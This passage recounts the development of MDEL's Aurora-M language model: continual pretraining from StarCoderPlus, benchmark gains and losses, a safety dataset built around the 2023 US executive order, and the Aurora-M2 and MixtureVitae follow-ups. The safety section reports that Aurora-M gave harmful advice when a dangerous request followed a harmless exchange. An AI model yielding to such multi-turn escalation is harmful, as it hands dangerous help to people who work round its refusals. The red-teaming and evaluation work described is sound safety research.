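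Both results support the part of MDEL's premise that separately trained experts can be combined into a useful model. They give less support to the way meow-1b combined them. Its experts never trained with a common partner or with connecting layers, and its router had learned only to recognize kinds of text, not which expert would best predict the next word.

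## From separate experts to Aurora-M

Aurora-M, which MDEL previewed on 24 January 2024, is a single model with 15.5 billion parameters rather than a merge of experts. MDEL made it by continual pretraining, which means training an existing model further on large amounts of new text. MDEL started with StarCoderPlus, a relative of the code model StarCoder with more English in its training data, and trained it on another 435 billion tokens of English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and code. Each Pythia expert had trained on at most 131 million tokens, so Aurora-M's extra training used more than 3,300 times as many tokens.

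### What changed and what carried over

Mishra and colleagues give no reason for the switch in their blog post, and neither do Nakamura and colleagues in their paper. Nakamura and colleagues do argue for building on an existing model, because training from scratch costs too much and open models such as BLOOM are weak in many languages. Neither point is an argument against training separate experts.

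The circumstances suggest some possible reasons. None of the five domain experts specialized in a language other than English, so merging them could not have produced a multilingual model. The group also had supercomputer time by then, which removed the main practical reason for training experts separately. According to the model card, MDEL's *The First Open Source Biden-Harris Executive Order Red-teamed Multilingual Model* (2024), many of the team also belonged to BigCode, the collaboration that built StarCoderPlus.

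Many of the people stayed, and they remained interested in specialized domains. The training data included financial filings, legal contracts, parliamentary debates, climate texts, chemical formulae and music notation. The volunteers had made several of these datasets themselves. One of them, Minipile Instruct, probably came from the earlier work, since it has nearly the same name as the instruction expert that P1ayer-1 had uploaded to MDEL's account. But the project now trained one set of parameters on all the domains together.

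### Two stages of training

The first stage covered about 377 billion tokens in 90,000 steps, and the second about 58 billion in 14,000 steps. Each step used 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the totals are easy to check:

$$2{,}048 \times 2{,}048 \times 90{,}000 \approx 377.5 \text{ billion}$$

$$2{,}048 \times 2{,}048 \times 14{,}000 \approx 58.7 \text{ billion}$$

Both match the published figures if the group rounded down. On the model card, MDEL gives the final training step as 103,000 instead of 104,000. A run of exactly 435 billion tokens would end near step 103,700, so the two step counts are probably the same number rounded differently.

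For the first stage, the volunteers gathered about 1.5 terabytes of text from public collections, including the Pile, and from MDEL's own datasets. They mixed in general instructions of fairly low quality. They removed poor English web pages with a fastText classifier that favored pages resembling those Wikipedia links to. Mishra and colleagues report that similar filters worked less well for the other four languages, which have fewer Wikipedia articles. For Finnish, they found no satisfactory reference text and used only standard cleaning.

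In the second stage, the volunteers tried to improve the model's responses. They used better instructions, added their safety dataset, and removed text with many numbers or symbols. They also raised the share of Wikipedia and Python code and lowered the share of English.

The training loss fell faster once this stage began. Mishra and colleagues suggest that cleaner instruction data may be the reason, but leave the question open. The drop is weak evidence that the model suddenly improved, because the training text changed at the same time, and clean, well-formatted text is easier to predict.

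### The LUMI supercomputer

The group trained Aurora-M on the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, using 32 nodes with four AMD MI250X processors each. All 128 processors worked on one model, so they needed the constant communication that branch-train-merge avoids. The volunteers had tested different numbers of nodes and found that doubling the number did not double the training speed. They chose 32 to get the most training out of their allocation, even though the run took longer than it would have with more nodes.

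The paper gives the training time as 48 days, while Mishra and colleagues write that it took 74 days "with server downtime". The two figures are consistent if the 48 days exclude downtime, which would then have totaled 26 days.

A rough calculation shows how hard the processors were working. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the extra training needed

$$6 \times 15.5 \times 10^{9} \times 435 \times 10^{9} \approx 4.0 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

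Over 48 days, that comes to about 76 trillion operations per second for each processor, or a fifth of its rated maximum. Mishra and colleagues call the training inefficient and blame the lack of an AMD version of FlashAttention, a way to compute attention that is faster and uses less memory. Its absence also limited them to sequences of 2,048 tokens.

### Gains and losses

The main risk of continual pretraining is catastrophic forgetting, so the most useful comparison is with StarCoderPlus, the model Aurora-M started from. The scores below are from 2024, and other models have long since surpassed them. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no worked examples.

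| Test | StarCoderPlus | Aurora-M |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish, average, zero-shot | 34.85 | 51.80 |
| Vietnamese, average, zero-shot | 32.44 | 37.40 |
| Hindi, average, zero-shot | 30.40 | 34.18 |
| Japanese summarization | 16.87 | 8.79 |
| English, average of six tests | 47.34 | 52.86 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, in English) | 13.57 | 36.47 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, in English) | 34.86 | 48.98 |
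| TriviaQA (general knowledge, in English) | 53.50 | 51.86 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues, in English) | 58.06 | 54.73 |
| HumanEval (writing Python, first attempt) | 26.83 | 29.27 |
| MultiPL-E (writing code in six other languages) | 21.01 | 20.08 |
| HumanEvalFix (repairing faulty code) | 4.7 | 14.2 |

Finnish improved the most, even though it was the one language for which the volunteers had no special quality filter. The Hindi gains were modest. Three of the four Hindi tests are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. StarCoderPlus scored 21% to 27% on them, no better than chance, and Aurora-M scored 28% to 36%. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the Hindi score fell from 48.77 to 43.31.

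The rise in the English average comes entirely from two tests, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0, which went up by 23 and 14 points. The average of the other four tests fell from 58.9 to 57.9. So the model kept most of its English ability but did not improve on all the tests.

The GSM8K score jumped in the second training stage, and the paper attributes the increase to the instruction data. That data included a set called GSM8K_Backward, which, judging by its name, reworks GSM8K problems. Training on similar problems is a fair way to improve, but if any were based on test questions, the score would overstate the gain.

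The coding results support the claim that Aurora-M avoided serious forgetting. Its gain on HumanEval amounts to four more solved problems out of 164, and its drop on MultiPL-E is under one point. The clearest loss is in Japanese summarization, where the score fell by almost half. That score counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference text, which is a crude measure of quality, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss.

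Llama-2-13B, a somewhat smaller general-purpose model from 2023, scored slightly higher than Aurora-M on the same English tests, with an average of 53.98. It did worse than Aurora-M in Hindi, averaging 30.13, and in Vietnamese, averaging 36.25. Aurora-M's strength was its combination of languages and code.

### A safety dataset based on a US order

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 on safe AI called for red-teaming of powerful models. MDEL used the order as a guide in building a dataset of about 5,000 instructions paired with safe responses. The instructions concern violence and self-harm; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; other crimes; privacy violations; and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

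The volunteers took many of the instructions from conversations that the AI company Anthropic had published, in which people tried to get harmful answers out of an AI assistant. They kept only the first request from each conversation and discarded those that didn't fit their categories. They created more instructions by filling in templates. OpenAI's GPT-4 then drafted safe responses, but most of these were bare refusals, which would have taught Aurora-M to be unhelpful. So the volunteers had Aurora-M expand the drafts, then edited the results or threw out unsafe ones. Five of them reviewed responses to a subset of about 1,000 instructions.

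Keeping only the first request left out harmful requests that people can work up to over several turns. In an example MDEL gives on the model card, Aurora-M refused a dangerous request when it came first, but gave harmful advice when the same request followed a harmless exchange.

The group tested the result with 40 English prompts, each translated into six other languages, for a total of 280. Four of the paper's authors scored the model's responses, and one of them had also edited responses for the training data. The scores improved after the safety training, but the 40 prompts cover seven categories, so each category has only about six distinct prompts. The translations show how the model behaves in other languages but add no new kinds of request. Outside scorers who did not know which version of the model had written each response would have made the evidence stronger.

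The paper names three areas where more safety training could help: weapons and dual-use technology, cyberattacks, and privacy. The first two are among the order's main concerns. Other tests gave mixed results. On the card, MDEL reports that the safety-trained version generally did better than the 90,000-step version on a set of harmful instructions, and matched or beat Llama 2. But its scores on Toxigen, a test of prejudice against minority groups, got worse as training went on. They were lower than Llama 2's for five groups, including Native Americans and people with mental disabilities.

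Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that what is safe or lawful varies by culture and country, and that they used a US-centred standard. They recommend red-teaming for several jurisdictions in future. The US-centred standard is a significant limitation for a model whose main purpose was to work in five languages, particularly as many of the safety instructions were in English.

The safety training also covers only one of the group's three released models, the red-teamed model. Nakamura and colleagues list two others, a base model and an instruct model, along with the safety dataset. They had trained the instruct model only on a public set of general instructions.

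### Did the order apply to Aurora-M?

The order's strictest requirements applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as having "at least tens of billions of parameters" and being highly capable at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Aurora-M has 15.5 billion parameters, while "tens of billions" would normally mean at least 20 billion. MDEL considered it "unclear" whether the model met the definition and did the red-teaming "as an exercise".

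The compute threshold leaves less room for doubt. Until the government set other criteria, the order required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Counting all of the roughly two trillion tokens, including those that StarCoderPlus had trained on, Aurora-M took about

$$6 \times 15.5 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

That is less than a five-hundredth of the threshold. The order set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Training Aurora-M took more operations than that, but its data was mostly ordinary text and code.

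The paper's first title mentions the order, which makes the red-teaming sound more official than it was. US agencies had not yet issued specific guidelines for red-teaming when MDEL wrote the card, so the group worked from its own reading of the order. The conference version still mentions the order in its abstract. The title change was probably not a response to President Donald Trump's revocation of the order on 20 January 2025, since authors normally finish conference papers well before the event.

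### Plans for new experts

The group remained interested in experts after Aurora-M. In the paper's conclusion, Nakamura and colleagues say they want to apply the same two-stage training to stronger base models, extend their safety work to multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), and develop domain-specific experts. Aurora-M could serve as a better seed model for these experts than Pythia, and GridRepublic's guide for training experts used it as one.

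Ontocord later merged experts again, using a method called TIES to combine two three-billion-parameter models, one for mathematics and one for fiction and lyrics. TIES drops each expert's smallest changes from the base model, in this case half of them. Where the remaining changes would move a parameter in opposite directions, it keeps only those in the direction with the larger total change, so they don't cancel out as they would in a plain average. This is more careful than the "naive weight averaging" of 2023, and the base model is larger.

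### Aurora-M2

In January 2025 the group announced a successor, Aurora-M2, a family of models with 3, 8 and 21 billion parameters. The team plans to release the whole training pipeline, including its methods for generating synthetic data. The models are to follow the EU AI Act, specifically Annex III, instead of the US order.

Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. It classifies systems by their use, so a general-purpose language model doesn't automatically fall under it. The team does not explain on its page how it would turn this list into training data or tests.

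The project seems to have grown out of an earlier European plan. Its GitHub description gives its former name as "SafeLLM", and EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body, describes a similarly named project, SafeLMM. SafeLMM was meant to develop multimodal models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, covering 31 languages, on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Its partners included Ontocord, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open AI datasets. Several members of the Aurora-M2 team work at Jülich or LAION, so the two names probably refer to the same project or to closely related ones. If so, the largest planned model had shrunk from 34 to 21 billion parameters by 2025.

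The group has released training data from the project. huu-ontocord's *aurora-m2* dataset combines cleaned text under permissive licenses, including government websites and video transcripts, for use in generating synthetic data.

A much larger dataset, *MixtureVitae* (Raj, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), followed. Its contributors write on the dataset card that it was built "as part of the Aurora-M2 project," and eight of the ten people on the Aurora-M2 team page also co-wrote the dataset's paper.

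MixtureVitae, a dataset of 211 billion tokens, addresses a legal problem that Aurora-M had left unresolved. MDEL had warned users that Aurora-M's training data included copyrighted material, though it believed this was fair use. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built MixtureVitae mainly from public domain or permissively licensed text and from synthetic text generated by permissively licensed models. They added some material, such as government websites, that they judged to carry little legal risk.

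The dataset includes all five domains of the original Pythia experts, but it is meant for training a single model on all the data. Nguyen and colleagues still made some small use of domains when preparing the text, grouping documents by website and packing related ones into the same training examples.

They tested the data by training models of 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters on it and on other datasets, keeping the design and settings the same. After 300 billion tokens of training, the largest model trained on their data solved 53% of GSM8K math problems, compared with 6% for the best model trained on another permissively licensed dataset. Most of this advantage came from including instructions and worked problems in pretraining, which Aurora-M had also done. In a smaller experiment, removing that material cut the GSM8K score from 47% to 3%. The dataset includes GSM8K's training problems,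 so the model had been trained on this type of question, but the results held up after the researchers removed test questions that overlapped with the training data.

The paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2026. That version, Nguyen's *MixtureVitae* (2026), links to the dataset, the experiment code and the trained models. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, a little over half the size of the smallest planned Aurora-M2 model. By late 2026 the group had apparently not released a finished Aurora-M2 in any of the three planned sizes.
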